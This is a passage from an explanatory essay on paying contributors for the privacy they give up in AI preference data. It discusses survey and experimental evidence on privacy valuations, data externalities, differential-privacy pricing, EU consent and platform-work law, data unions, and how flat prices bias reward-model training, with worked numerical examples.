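The users most worried about their data valued avoiding training at almost $7. For preference data, though, the value of avoiding human review is probably more important. When an OpenAI contractor on Project Lily compares replies to a real prompt, the user's data is both reviewed by a person and used for training. In Zou's model, the values of avoiding review and training add up to $14.17 a month, nearly four-fifths of which is for avoiding review. A payment based on the ε of the finished model would not cover the contractor's reading.

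These choices were hypothetical, and users seem less determined to protect their privacy in practice. Only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, and about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou, who works at the company Profound, describes the dollar figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The figures also measure willingness to pay, which is usually lower than asking prices. If asking prices for chats were the usual 2.92 times willingness to pay, $14.17 would become $41, and with the gift-card ratio it would become $78. Nobody has measured the ratio for chats.

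A smaller survey suggests that users find it fairly acceptable to trade their chats for a reward. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they would let a chatbot see in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), willingness averaged 61 for chat history, 37 for search history, 27 for device access and 25 for email. Yet 82 percent called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than email.

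One likely reason for the mismatch is that the chatbot company already has the chats, so users lose little by agreeing. The $200 seems to have made little difference. When Tran and colleagues offered only more personal answers in return, willingness to share chat history was 63, slightly higher than with the subscription, so the ratings can't be used as prices.

Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Sharing without telling them lowered the appropriateness rating by about four points out of 100, compared with asking for consent first. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. This seems to conflict with Zou's finding that people care a great deal about who reads their chats. But Tran and colleagues varied seven details at once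 in a paragraph of text, and the average rating was low, at 38, so some participants may have objected to the sharing itself and skimmed the rest.

### Selling posts

Posts on X, formerly Twitter, make it easier to study people's willingness to sell their online data, because users can download their own archive. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,250 American users each. Both used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which the participant names the lowest price she would take and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. As in the auctions, her own number doesn't set what she is paid, so she does best to name her true price.

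Between 62 and 67 percent of participants were willing to sell their data. In the marketplace version of the first experiment, about 64 percent named a price within the range the researchers had suggested, either 25 cents to $1 or $1 to $1.75. Earlier studies had offered $5 to $10 for the same kind of data.

The low prices need careful interpretation. In the marketplace version, a sale required at least 25 buyers, so someone who asked for 50 cents could expect at least $12.50 in total. This doesn't fully explain the low prices, because people who dealt with a single buyer named similar ones. But a participant who wanted $5 had little reason to state that exact price when the computer would never draw one that high, and the suggested range may also have influenced her answer. At the end, Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants that nobody would collect their data, so no sale took place.

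A tool that removed sensitive material before the sale didn't significantly change people's willingness to sell their archives. If the same held for preference data, a buyer who spent money on protection couldn't count on more people accepting. But the result might only mean that participants didn't trust the tool or didn't know what their archives contained. Among those who refused to sell, 40 to 45 percent said they were unsure what was in their archives.

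### Known and unknown risks

Some of the instability in people's prices may come from not knowing what they are risking. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a personalised one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, participants had to give an AI system three facts about themselves. The system might then leak the facts to a seller's pricing program, and a leak would cost the participant 30 coins.

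The researchers told some participants that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, and others only that it lay between 10 and 50 percent. A comparison group faced the same financial risk from a random surcharge, without any leak. Any difference from this group therefore reflects dislike of the leak itself rather than of losing money.

When the risk was known, about half of every group chose personalisation. When it was unknown, 56 percent of the comparison group did, compared with 42 percent of those whose answers about their preferences might leak and 34 percent of those whose age, gender and income might leak. Even at a 50 percent risk, the personalised basket was worth an average of 35 − 15 = 20 coins, the same as the standard one. The result for age, gender and income is fairly solid, but the one for preferences only just passes the usual test of significance.

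Erlei and colleagues also asked people to bid for a label that would guarantee no leaks in a second round. The bids averaged close to 15 coins, which the researchers interpret as a strong demand for transparency. But bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so the average would have been about the same if people had no idea what to bid and picked the middle. The comparison group bid about as much to remove only the surcharge.

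In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from his own online field experiment. He argues that people who say they care about privacy and then disclose a lot are responding to uncertainty about the risk more than giving in to temptation. This suggests that a buyer of preference data could cheaply lower asking prices by telling contractors, such as Outlier's, which developer will get their judgments, who will read them and how long the developer will keep them. Some contractors would otherwise want payment for that uncertainty.

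### No price for a preference label

No published study seems to have asked contributors what they would accept for the privacy they lose by comparing answers. Two projects come close. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of how people use the chatbot, paid 300 users $5 each for their conversation histories and $1 each for the feedback they had given on ChatGPT's messages. Each person had about 460 conversations, so the $5 comes to about one cent per conversation. Because the researchers set the prices, the figures show only that these 300 people accepted them, not how many others would have wanted more.

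In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five hired labellers stated how many dollars they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. This measures how much better the answer is. A researcher could use the same software to ask labellers for the least they would accept to let the developer keep their judgments, and then compare the amounts for questions about abortion and about pasta. The experiment would be simple, and the auctions described earlier depend on its result.

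### Invented on the spot, or dependent on context

These results may mean that people construct a price when asked for one, using whatever the question supplies. The best evidence is the gift card experiment, where the share of women choosing anonymity went from 10 to 52 percent even though the data, the recipient and the two possible outcomes were identical. The students who sold a fact for a small sum and then demanded more for it also support this reading.

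The same doubt applies to the preferences being sold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who label data for AI developers often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, the majority judgment about harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Nadia could be making up both her choice between two answers on abortion and the price she wants for it.

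The other reading is that people do place a real value on their privacy, but the value depends on what they disclose and to whom. Several of the results are too orderly for participants to have purely invented their answers. Lin's participants wanted more for facts about their children than for their gender. Zou's users would pay more to keep a sensitive conversation from human reviewers than an ordinary one, but they disliked advertising about equally in both cases. In Grossklags and Acquisti's study, students who said they were concerned about privacy generally asked for more money.

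In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, Lee and Weber (2025) had people trade off privacy in one kind of personal information against privacy in another, and tested whether each person's choices could all come from a single ranking. For example, someone who picks combination A when she could have had B shouldn't pick B when she could have A with something to spare. In total, 63 percent of people passed, about the same share as in experiments on other topics. Passing shows that a person knows which disclosures she minds more, but not that she knows what either is worth in dollars.

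That distinction reconciles most of the evidence. People seem fairly reliable at judging which disclosures are worse, but unreliable at judging how much money would make up for them. The context reading doesn't easily explain the gift card result, unless women took the first card they received as a sign of how much privacy was normal.

If prices are constructed, a truthful auction would only get Nadia to report honestly a number that came from the wording of the offer, which the buyer chooses. A platform could make monitoring the default and let contributors pay to opt out, knowing that few would. Acquisti and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and sell more of it. Scale's screenshots could by themselves lower the price its contributors ask for their privacy. If bids can be shifted this way, a fair price would have to be based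 on something else, such as an estimate of the harm the contributor risks or a rule about who holds the data before bargaining starts. Grossklags and Acquisti point out that the same people would put different prices on the same data depending on whether the law gives them a right to it or leaves them to protect it themselves.

If prices are real but depend on context, bids are useful, but each applies only to the terms on which the contributor made it. Nadia's price for letting a program train on her choices wouldn't cover a contractor reading her prompts, and a developer who later passed the data to someone else would owe her a new offer.

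A buyer of preference data can treat the data as the contributors' own until they sell it, tell them who will see it, and ask them to bid the least they would accept. He can also ask a few contributors, chosen at random, how much pay they would give up to have their choices deleted. If the two amounts are close, he can put some trust in the bids. If one is five times the other, the bids are a poor guide to what contributors lose, and paying only the lower amount would favour the buyer.

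## Effects on other people, and objections to selling privacy

A contributor who knows exactly what her privacy is worth to her may still harm other people by selling it. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same church and tend to judge answers about abortion alike. When Ana sells her choices, the buyer learns something about Ben too. Ben isn't paid for this, and he can't charge as much for his own choices because the buyer can already guess many of them. Economists call a deal's effect on someone outside it an externality.

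### Too much data at too low a price

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a buyer who wants to estimate a trait of each person, such as how strongly she disapproves of abortion. Each person's data is a noisy measurement of that trait. Her privacy loss, called leaked information, is the reduction in the buyer's squared error when estimating her trait. People sell if the price covers the additional leak their own sale causes.

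Let ρ be the correlation between Ana's trait and Ben's, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If traits and noise both have a variance of 1, then

leak about Ben from his own data alone = 1/2

leak about Ben from Ana's data alone = ρ²/2

further leak if Ben sells after Ana = (2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

Suppose knowing a person's trait perfectly is worth $100 to the buyer and costs that person $120. If Ana and Ben are unrelated, each one's data is worth $50 to the buyer and costs its owner $60, so neither sells. That is the right outcome, since they value their privacy more than the buyer values their data.

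Now let ρ be 0.8. If Ana sells, the buyer learns 32 percent of what there is to know about Ben. Ben's own data would raise this to 59.5 percent, and the extra 27.5 points cost him only $33.03. Ana is in the same position if she expects Ben to sell. The buyer therefore offers each of them $33.03, and both accept.

| | Ana | Ben | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the data | −$71.43 | −$71.43 | +$119.05 | −$23.81 |
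| Payment | +$33.03 | +$33.03 | −$66.06 | $0 |
| Result | −$38.40 | −$38.40 | +$52.99 | −$23.81 |

Ana and Ben both sell voluntarily, and each ends up $38.40 worse off than if the buyer had never come. The deal still counts as individually rational, because Ben would lose the same $38.40 through Ana's data if he refused.

This outcome depends on what Ana and Ben expect of each other. If each expected the other to refuse, neither would sell for $33.03. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the buyer gets the outcome he prefers. But he could also get both to sell by offering Ana $60, enough to make her sell whatever Ben does, and then offering Ben $33.03, and he would still make about $26.

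People who never sell can lose even more. If Ana's valuation is $50 and Ben's is $500, Ana sells for $25 and Ben keeps his data. The buyer makes $57, but what he learns about Ben from Ana's data costs Ben $160. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market works well if other people's data reveals nothing about those who value their privacy more than the buyer values their data. If those people resemble people who sell cheaply, the market usually doesn't work well. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

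A correlation of 0.8 is high for opinions, but weaker correlations can also lower prices a lot when many people sell. With a correlation of 0.3, one other seller lowers Ben's price from $60 to $56, and by the model's formula 1,000 other sellers lower it to about $35. This could also explain the low prices in some experiments. People may care a great deal about their privacy and still ask for little because they think companies can already guess most of what they would be selling.

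### When other people's data helps

One person's data can also benefit others. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that buys shoppers' data, uses it to give other shoppers recommendations and sells it to a firm that sets prices. Shoppers gain when data from similar shoppers shows them what they will like, but lose when the firm uses it to charge them closer to the most they would pay. If shoppers already know their own tastes well, they learn little and lose overall.

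In both models, the buyer pays each person only for how her own data affects her. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people dislike being known, so leaks about Ben always hurt him, whereas Bergemann and colleagues calculate his loss or gain from what happens in the shop. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) similarly finds that when one firm discloses its data, another firm's customers can gain or lose, depending on which side of a pricing threshold they are on.

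Preference data is probably closer to the shopping model. If Ana's choices teach a chatbot to discuss abortion in a way that suits her, the chatbot's approach will probably suit Ben too. He is harmed only if someone uses the data or the chatbot to work out what he believes and then acts on it.

### What ε leaves out

Pricing by ε does not account for this harm. Ben contributed nothing, so his ε is 0 and v times ε is $0, no matter how much the model reveals about people like him.

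*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a study in the early 1950s. The study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premiums. The paper argues that the study didn't violate Rick's privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without him. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) takes the opposite view, that an accurate inference from other people's records can harm someone as much as a leak of his own. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) points out that the two sides mean different things by privacy. The first is concerned with what difference the use of a person's data made, and the second with what an observer ends up knowing about him.

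*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) shows that when n people's data is perfectly correlated, the limit on what an observer can learn about each of them can rise from ε to nε. A small ε therefore still protects small groups. If eight members of Ben's church contribute at ε = 0.1 and always agree with him, the result can change an observer's odds about Ben by a factor of at most e^0.8, or 2.2. If 1,000 such members contribute, the limit is e^100, which gives him no protection.

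The theories also differ on how a person's price should change when others sell. In Ghosh and Roth's formula, the payment rises with v, the loss a contributor expects if she stays out. If other people's data has already raised Nadia's risk of losing her job from 1 to 5 percent, v rises from $200 to $1,000, and her payment at ε = 0.01 rises from $2 to $10. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, her price falls, because they calculate what her data actually adds to her loss, while Ghosh and Roth calculate the most it could add.

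For preference data, the differential privacy view is the better basis for payment. A reward model is useful only if it predicts the preferences of people who never contributed. If every correct prediction about someone like Ben counted as a privacy loss, the developer would owe money to everyone whose preferences the model predicted correctly. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) makes the same point about law: a rule against all inference would prevent anyone from publishing anything useful. Ben needs a different protection, such as a contract that forbids the buyer from using the records to guess particular people's religion or politics.

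Acemoglu and colleagues propose a technical solution in which people give their data to a trusted mediator, who removes whatever predicts the data of those who don't want to sell. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the mediator would subtract 0.8 times Ben's reading from Ana's, and the remainder would reveal nothing about Ben. But Ben would have to give the mediator his data to keep it from the buyer. The method also removes what Ana and Ben have in common, which is what a developer of a chatbot for both of them wants to learn.

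They also consider taxes on data sales. A separate tax for each person could stop the harmful sales without stopping the others, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy and how people's data are correlated. A uniform tax is sure to help only if the market as a whole does more harm than good.

### Objections to paying for privacy at all

Some critics object to these sales at any price. One argument is that consent makes a sale fair only if the seller could reasonably have refused, and many contractors can't reasonably refuse because they need the money for rent. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues similarly that because refusing monitoring at work usually means leaving the job, consent is only a "facade" of protection for people "who must work to live".

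But need also drives people to take ordinary jobs, and banning privacy payments would leave poor people with the same rent and fewer ways to pay it. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse a platform that makes giving up privacy a condition of work. If Nadia could do the same comparisons for $15 unmonitored or $18 monitored, keeping her privacy would cost her $3, whereas on Outlier's monitored projects it costs her the whole session's pay. A buyer can therefore answer much of the objection by paying for the loss of privacy separately from the work.

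Another objection is that the poor will sell first. A dollar matters more to a poor person, who may ask for $20 where a rich person who minds disclosure equally asks for $200. Auctions buy from the lowest bidders, so the poor would lose their privacy while the rich kept theirs. Defenders can answer that the poor would also get the money, and that an auction like FairQuery pays most sellers more than they asked for. The externality weakens this answer, because poor people's data also predicts the choices of other poor people who didn't sell and got nothing. A buyer could recruit fixed numbers from each income group, but would then have to ask people about their income.

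The broadest objection is that nobody should be able to sell their privacy, because it also protects other people. The secret ballot is an example of such a protection. If voters could sell proof of how they voted, employers could demand it, and anyone who refused would look suspicious. The same could happen with views on abortion once most people had sold data about theirs.

However, people often give up privacy to friends, doctors and the readers of their memoirs, and few would forbid that. Someone who sells the use of 300 ratings also keeps her privacy in everything else. The objection is convincing for a few kinds of data, such as proof of a vote, but much less so for preference data in general. When Nadia sells her opinion of a pasta recipe, the sale doesn't seem to reduce anyone's freedom.

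Companies already take much of this data without paying, by training on users' chats by default, and anyone raising the three objections has to address this. Banning only payment would cost contributors money without protecting anyone who is already exposed. But payment may still do harm, since it may draw out opinions that people would never have typed into a chatbot. A critic can consistently oppose both paying for the data and taking it for free. *Data Laws at Work* recommends that laws prohibit harmful uses of workers' data instead of relying on transparency and consent.

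### What European law allows

European Union law lets people exchange personal data for money or services, but they keep some control over it afterwards. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's highest court, argued that providing data for commercial use can be a form of payment. The case concerns Facebook's 2015 statement that it "is and remains free". She thinks companies may offer such exchanges but may not call them free, according to the court's press release, *Advocate General Medina* (2026). Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they agree with her, the ruling could also affect chatbot companies that require users to allow training on their chats.

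Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if people give it freely, and they can withdraw it at any time. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this rule to large platforms that charge users who refuse tracking. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the fee must not be so high that it pushes people into consenting, and those who refuse should not lose access to the service. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion saying that “consent or pay” models should offer real choice* reports that the board also advised platforms to consider a free version that uses less data.

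A privacy payment reverses this arrangement, because the buyer pays people who agree instead of charging those who refuse. By the same tests, a small bonus on top of a wage is probably easier to defend than a payment that makes up most of a contractor's income. Regulators do look at rewards, and in June 2026 Norway's regulator fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner (€1.8 million) over forced consent in its loyalty club, according to *I told them forced consent was unlawful* by Hanff (2026), a campaigner who had warned the company five years earlier.

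The right to withdraw consent is hard for a buyer to honor fully once the data has been used. Suppose Nadia receives $600 for 300 comparisons and withdraws a month later. The developer can delete her records, but they have already influenced the reward model and the chatbot. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain both without her data, which is expensive. If the developer demanded the $600 back, she might not be able to afford to withdraw, and her consent would hardly be freely given. A better contract would pay her for each training run or month of use and let her keep what she had earned if she withdrew. Differential privacy would also help, because at a small ε the model is almost the same as one trained without her data. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this in place of retraining.

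Companies can avoid asking for consent by relying on "legitimate interests", as Scale does for screen monitoring. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted on 10 November, set three conditions. The company's interest must be lawful and clearly stated, there must be no less intrusive method that works as well, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. A company that meets these conditions doesn't need anyone's agreement, so it has little reason to pay for privacy. The largest platforms may face a stricter rule. Joint guidelines that the board and the European Commission put out for consultation would require them to get separate consent to combine data from different services, including for AI training (Digital Watch's *Public consultation* summarises them).

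Contractors should also gain rights under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It gives platform workers information about automated systems, human review of important decisions and a right to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It also forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotions and personal beliefs, according to *Data Laws at Work*. The limits on data in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) concern automated monitoring and decision-making, so they probably restrict how a platform manages Nadia, for instance by suspending her for unusual moral judgments, and not which questions it may ask her. Read literally, though, the ban on processing data about beliefs could rule out comparisons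 about abortion.

Most contractors can't use these rights yet, because only four of the 27 EU countries met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Of the countries whose regulators received complaints about Outlier, only Italy was on that list.

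Existing rights have also achieved little at work. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) draws on reports from experts in ten EU countries and finds that enforcement is weak and uneven. Drivers for Uber and Ola won important court cases over access to their data, but *Data Laws at Work* finds that they couldn't turn these victories into broad improvements in pay or job security. Gaudio and Nogarede conclude that workers need collective rights as well as individual ones.

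### Bargaining together

Collective bargaining could correct the externality directly. If Ana and Ben sold only as a pair, they would take into account what each one's data reveals about the other. They would need at least $142.86 together, and the buyer would pay at most $119.05, so the harmful sale wouldn't happen. If each had a valuation of $80 instead of $120, they would need $95.24 and could still make a deal. If they sold separately, they would get only $44.04.

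But this works only if most people who resemble them join. If nine people outside the union have sold, each with a correlation of 0.8 to Ben and to one another, the buyer already knows 69 percent of what there is to know about him. With a valuation of $120, Ben could get only $9 for his own data. A developer also needs only a sample of the public, so chatbot users with common opinions would have little bargaining power. The developer could learn almost the same things from others. People with unusual views have more bargaining power, as long as few of them sell separately.

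Contributors could organise as a data union, a data cooperative or a data trust. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) distinguishes unions, which negotiate terms with outside buyers, from cooperatives, whose members govern and use their shared data themselves. In a trust, trustees manage the data for the people it comes from. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) proposes temporary unions that form around the needs of a particular training task. Such unions could suit preference data, since the contractors on an abortion project have more in common as sellers than all of Outlier's contractors do.

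The best results so far come from ordinary unions. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won consent and pay rules for digital replicas of its members, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Journalists at *Le Monde* used their union's leverage to secure 25 percent of the revenue from the newspaper's AI deal. But *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only seven of 24 major data deals paid the people who had created the material. These unions already represented people whose work was hard to replace. Outlier's contractors, by contrast, work alone, often don't know which developer they are working for, and compete with people in many countries.

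People who bargain collectively over their data may face a legal obstacle, because competition law can treat independent contractors who agree on a price as a cartel. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) therefore asks American regulators to declare that such bargaining doesn't break antitrust law.

Contractors might do better to bargain first over terms that protect everyone, such as removing the trackers and banning attempts to identify people. When Spirit Airlines sold its data, the flight attendants' union won limits of this kind rather than money. A union would find it harder to agree on a price. If most members would accept $40 and a few want $400, the union will probably settle near the lower figure. Those few can refuse to sell, but the buyer will still learn about them from the members who do.

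## How prices decide whose values are learned

A single price for everyone, whether a union or a developer sets it, mainly attracts the people who mind disclosure least. If they also judge answers differently from everyone else, the price changes what the model learns.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to compare two answers to the prompt "Should I tell my boss that I take antidepressants?" Answer X advises keeping quiet. Two hundred of the people have had treatment for depression, and 80 percent of them prefer X, compared with 30 percent of the other 800. The true share who prefer X is therefore (160 + 240) / 1,000, or 40 percent. The cost to each person of revealing a choice is spread evenly between $0 and $4 among the untreated people, and between $0 and $10 among the treated people.

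The developer offers everyone $3 on top of the wage, and 600 untreated people but only 60 treated people accept. X gets 180 votes from the untreated people and 48 from the treated people, for a total of 228 out of 660, or 34.5 percent. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the other answer 0.64 points higher than X, instead of 0.41.

Raising the price a little buys more data but doesn't reduce the bias. At $4 the developer gets 880 contributors, and X still has 34.5 percent, because both groups have grown in proportion. A flat price only starts to help above $4, when there are no more untreated people to recruit, and getting everyone takes $10 each. (FairQuery's guess that the missing people split evenly would give 39.8 percent here, but only by luck.)

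### Weighting the people who accept

Inverse-probability weighting weights each contributor by one divided by her probability of taking part. Each untreated contributor counts as 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 people and each treated one as 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33. The weighted number who prefer X is then 180/0.75 + 48/0.30 = 400 out of 1,000, which is the correct 40 percent. To train a reward model with these weights, the developer multiplies each contributor's term in the training loss by her weight.

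To correct the bias that privacy concerns caused, the developer has to know how common treatment is among the 1,000 and which contributors have had it. Health statistics might show how common it is, but only the contributors can say whether they have had treatment, and doing so means disclosing more private information.

Weighting can't help if nobody in a group accepts. Suppose the treated people's costs started at $3.50. Then all the contributors would be untreated, 30 percent of them would prefer X, and the weight for treated people would be one over zero. The developer would know only that the true share lies between 24 percent, if none of the missing 200 prefer X, and 44 percent, if all do. Some people seem to refuse any price. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment on Facebook data, 18 percent of valuations were refusals to share at any price, though only 3.7 percent of people refused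 for all five kinds of data.

Estimates also become unreliable when very few people in a group accept. At 50 cents, ten treated people would accept, and each would count as 20 people. If the number of them who preferred X happened to be six rather than eight, the overall estimate would drop by four points.

The hardest error to detect arises when willingness to contribute is linked to opinion within a group. Treated people who mind disclosure most may already have had trouble at work, which would make them especially likely to prefer X. Suppose 80 percent of all treated people prefer X, but only 60 percent of those with costs below $3 do. Weighting then gives an overall estimate of 36 percent instead of the correct 40, and the contributors' choices would not reveal the error.

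### Paying more, or making offers at random

The developer could instead offer treated people $7.50. Three quarters of them would accept, the same proportion as of untreated people offered $3. X would get 180 + 120 = 300 of 750 votes, or 40 percent, without weights. The developer would need to know who has had treatment before making the offers, and how high each group's costs go.

A third option is to pick people at random and offer them enough that everyone accepts. For the $1,980 that the flat $3 offer costs, the developer can pay 198 people $10 each, though he gets far fewer comparisons. Because nobody refuses, a link between willingness and opinion doesn't bias the sample, and he doesn't need to know who has had treatment.

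The table compares the options. The last column shows the estimate when treated people with low costs are less likely to prefer X, as above.

| Offer | Contributors | Spending | Estimate | Typical random error | Estimate if willingness tracks opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 to everyone | 660 | $1,980 | 34.5% | 1.8 points | 32.7% |
| $3 to everyone, with weights | 660 | $1,980 | 40% | 1.8 points | 36.0% |
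| $3, or $7.50 if treated | 750 | $2,925 | 40% | 1.6 points | 39.4% |
| $10 to 198 random people | 198 | $1,980 | 40% | 3.5 points | 40% |

The higher price for treated people adds little precision. If the developer spent the same $2,925 on a flat price of about $3.65 and used weights, the random error would be almost identical. The higher price helps by bringing in treated people who mind disclosure more, so the developer has less to guess about those who stay away.

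Random offers can also test the weights. A developer who recruits most people at $3 could offer $10 to a few dozen chosen at random in each group. If those who accept answer differently from the people in their group who accepted $3, willingness to contribute is related to opinion within the group, and the weights can't be trusted.

### The best use of a limited budget

*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) works out the best way to combine random offers with weights. The buyer knows how costs are distributed but not how they relate to people's answers, so he plans for the worst possible relationship. He posts a menu of options, each with a price and a probability that the sale goes through.

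In one example, health officials want to know the average body weight of a population. Revealing their weight costs half the people nothing, a quarter $4 and a quarter $8. The budget is $7 per person. The best menu gives each person a choice between a certain sale at $7.20 and a four-in-five chance of a sale at $8. People with a cost of $8 would lose money on the certain sale, so they take the chance, and the officials count each one they weigh as 1.25 people. Everyone else takes the certain sale.

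With a large enough budget, the buyer purchases from everyone. With a smaller one, the best chance of buying from a person with cost c is

A(c) = a constant, for costs up to a threshold

A(c) = α / √c, for costs above it

where α is set so that the buyer spends the whole budget. Here c is the virtual cost, as in Fallah and colleagues' mechanism. The square root comes from balancing two effects. Someone who sells with chance A counts as 1/A people, so her contribution to the variance of the estimate rises with 1/A. Her expected cost to the buyer rises with A times c. The best compromise makes A proportional to 1/√c, so a person with four times the virtual cost sells half as often and counts twice as much.

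In the antidepressant example, with a budget of $1,980, the formula gives people with costs up to about $1 a 56 percent chance of selling at $4.16. The chance falls to 28 percent for people with costs just under $4. People with higher costs have a 10 to 12 percent chance of selling, at prices close to $10. About 384 people sell. If the developer divides by the total of the weights, the typical random error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the random $10 offers. He doesn't have to ask about treatment, and a link between willingness to sell and opinion does no harm, because the weights depend on each person's own cost rather than her group's average.

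But choosing from the menu reveals private information just as a bid does, since only treated people would pick a 10 percent chance at $10. Chen and colleagues don't count this loss of privacy in the cost of contributing data, and they assume that nobody can make up data.

Chen and colleagues extend the method to regression, assuming that people's costs may depend on the outcome but not on the features used to predict it. This assumption fits a reward model fairly well if the platform assigns prompts at random, because the features then come from the prompts and answers, and only the choice is private. It fits badly when contributors write their own prompts.

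Chen and Zheng (2018), in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, drop the assumption that the buyer knows the distribution of costs. People arrive in random order and state their costs. For each arrival, the buyer calculates the best rule as if the population consisted of everyone who came before, plus one person with the highest possible cost. He spends more per person early on, when he knows least, so the hundredth person's share of the budget is a tenth of the first person's. Apart from small terms, the variance is at most 16 times what a buyer who knew all the costs could guarantee. This bound allows a random error four times as large, so it doesn't guarantee a cheap survey.

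Chen and Zheng also consider a buyer who will accept some bias in exchange for a narrower margin of error. A nearly optimal rule ignores everyone above some cost and widens the margin to allow for whatever they might have said. In the antidepressant example, ignoring the 120 people with costs above $4 would widen the margin by 12 points. This makes more sense in a small survey, where random error is large anyway, than in a big preference dataset, where random error is smaller but the 12 points remain.

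### Defaults and suggested prices

All these methods take people's costs as given, but how the buyer presents the offer also influences those costs. Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured how the presentation changes who sells. They recruited 5,028 American Facebook users in early 2022, 2,010 through Facebook advertisements and the rest through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants priced five kinds of data: their profile page, posts, likes, friends and followers, and answers to the survey itself.

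For each kind, participants said yes or no to each price on a list and then typed in their exact valuation. As in Alizadeh and Gilardi's experiments, a randomly drawn price gave them a reason to be honest. The researchers varied the range of prices, which was either $0 to $50 or $50 to $100. They also varied whether the preselected answer was "yes" (an opt-out default), "no" (opt-in), or neither.

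In the published version, valuations were 22 percent lower with the opt-out default than with opt-in. The low price range mentioned earlier had a larger effect, at 37 percent. But it also provoked some people into refusing to share at any price. Such refusals rose from 15.5 to 21.2 percent, though some participants may have chosen that option to avoid the trouble of naming a figure.

People with low valuations tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and the price range influenced these groups more. The correlation between a person's average valuation and the effect of the price range was −0.46. The researchers measured both on a logarithmic scale, where a shift of $10 counts for more at $20 than at $80, so the correlation probably overstates the difference in dollars. The default's effect was almost unrelated to valuations.

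A buyer who picks whichever presentation brings in the most data can therefore make the bias worse. Suppose a low suggested price halves the costs of the 800 untreated people in the example but lowers those of the treated people by only a tenth. The developer can then recruit 660 people by paying $1.56 each, but only 35 of them have had treatment, and the estimate falls from 34.5 to 32.6 percent. The effect reverses if the developer pays $7.50. All the untreated people would accept that price anyway, so the low suggestion can only add treated people, and it raises the estimate from 37.9 to 38.6 percent.

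Lin and Strulov-Shlain found both effects in their data. At each price, they compared the presentation that brought in the most people with the one whose sellers were most like the full sample. Switching to the more representative one removed 46 percent of the bias on average and lost 8 percent of the data. They measured bias by age, income, education and other traits, so the study doesn't show whether the sellers' opinions also became more representative. Still, a developer with plenty of data should probably accept an 8 percent loss. In a preference dataset, the wording of an offer can also change the answers themselves, as in the consent experiments by Treiman and colleagues.

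### Who makes the comparisons

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey. If the contributors come from a narrow group, the model can pick up their biases. But developers have rarely recruited contributors the way pollsters do. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared three public datasets: Anthropic's, which several of the privacy experiments described earlier used; PRISM, from 2024; and their own, Community Alignment, built at Meta.

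| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Contributors | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Contributors in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 | 2,215 |

On average, each of Anthropic's 115 contributors made almost 1,500 comparisons, so a handful of people with unusual views could noticeably affect the result.

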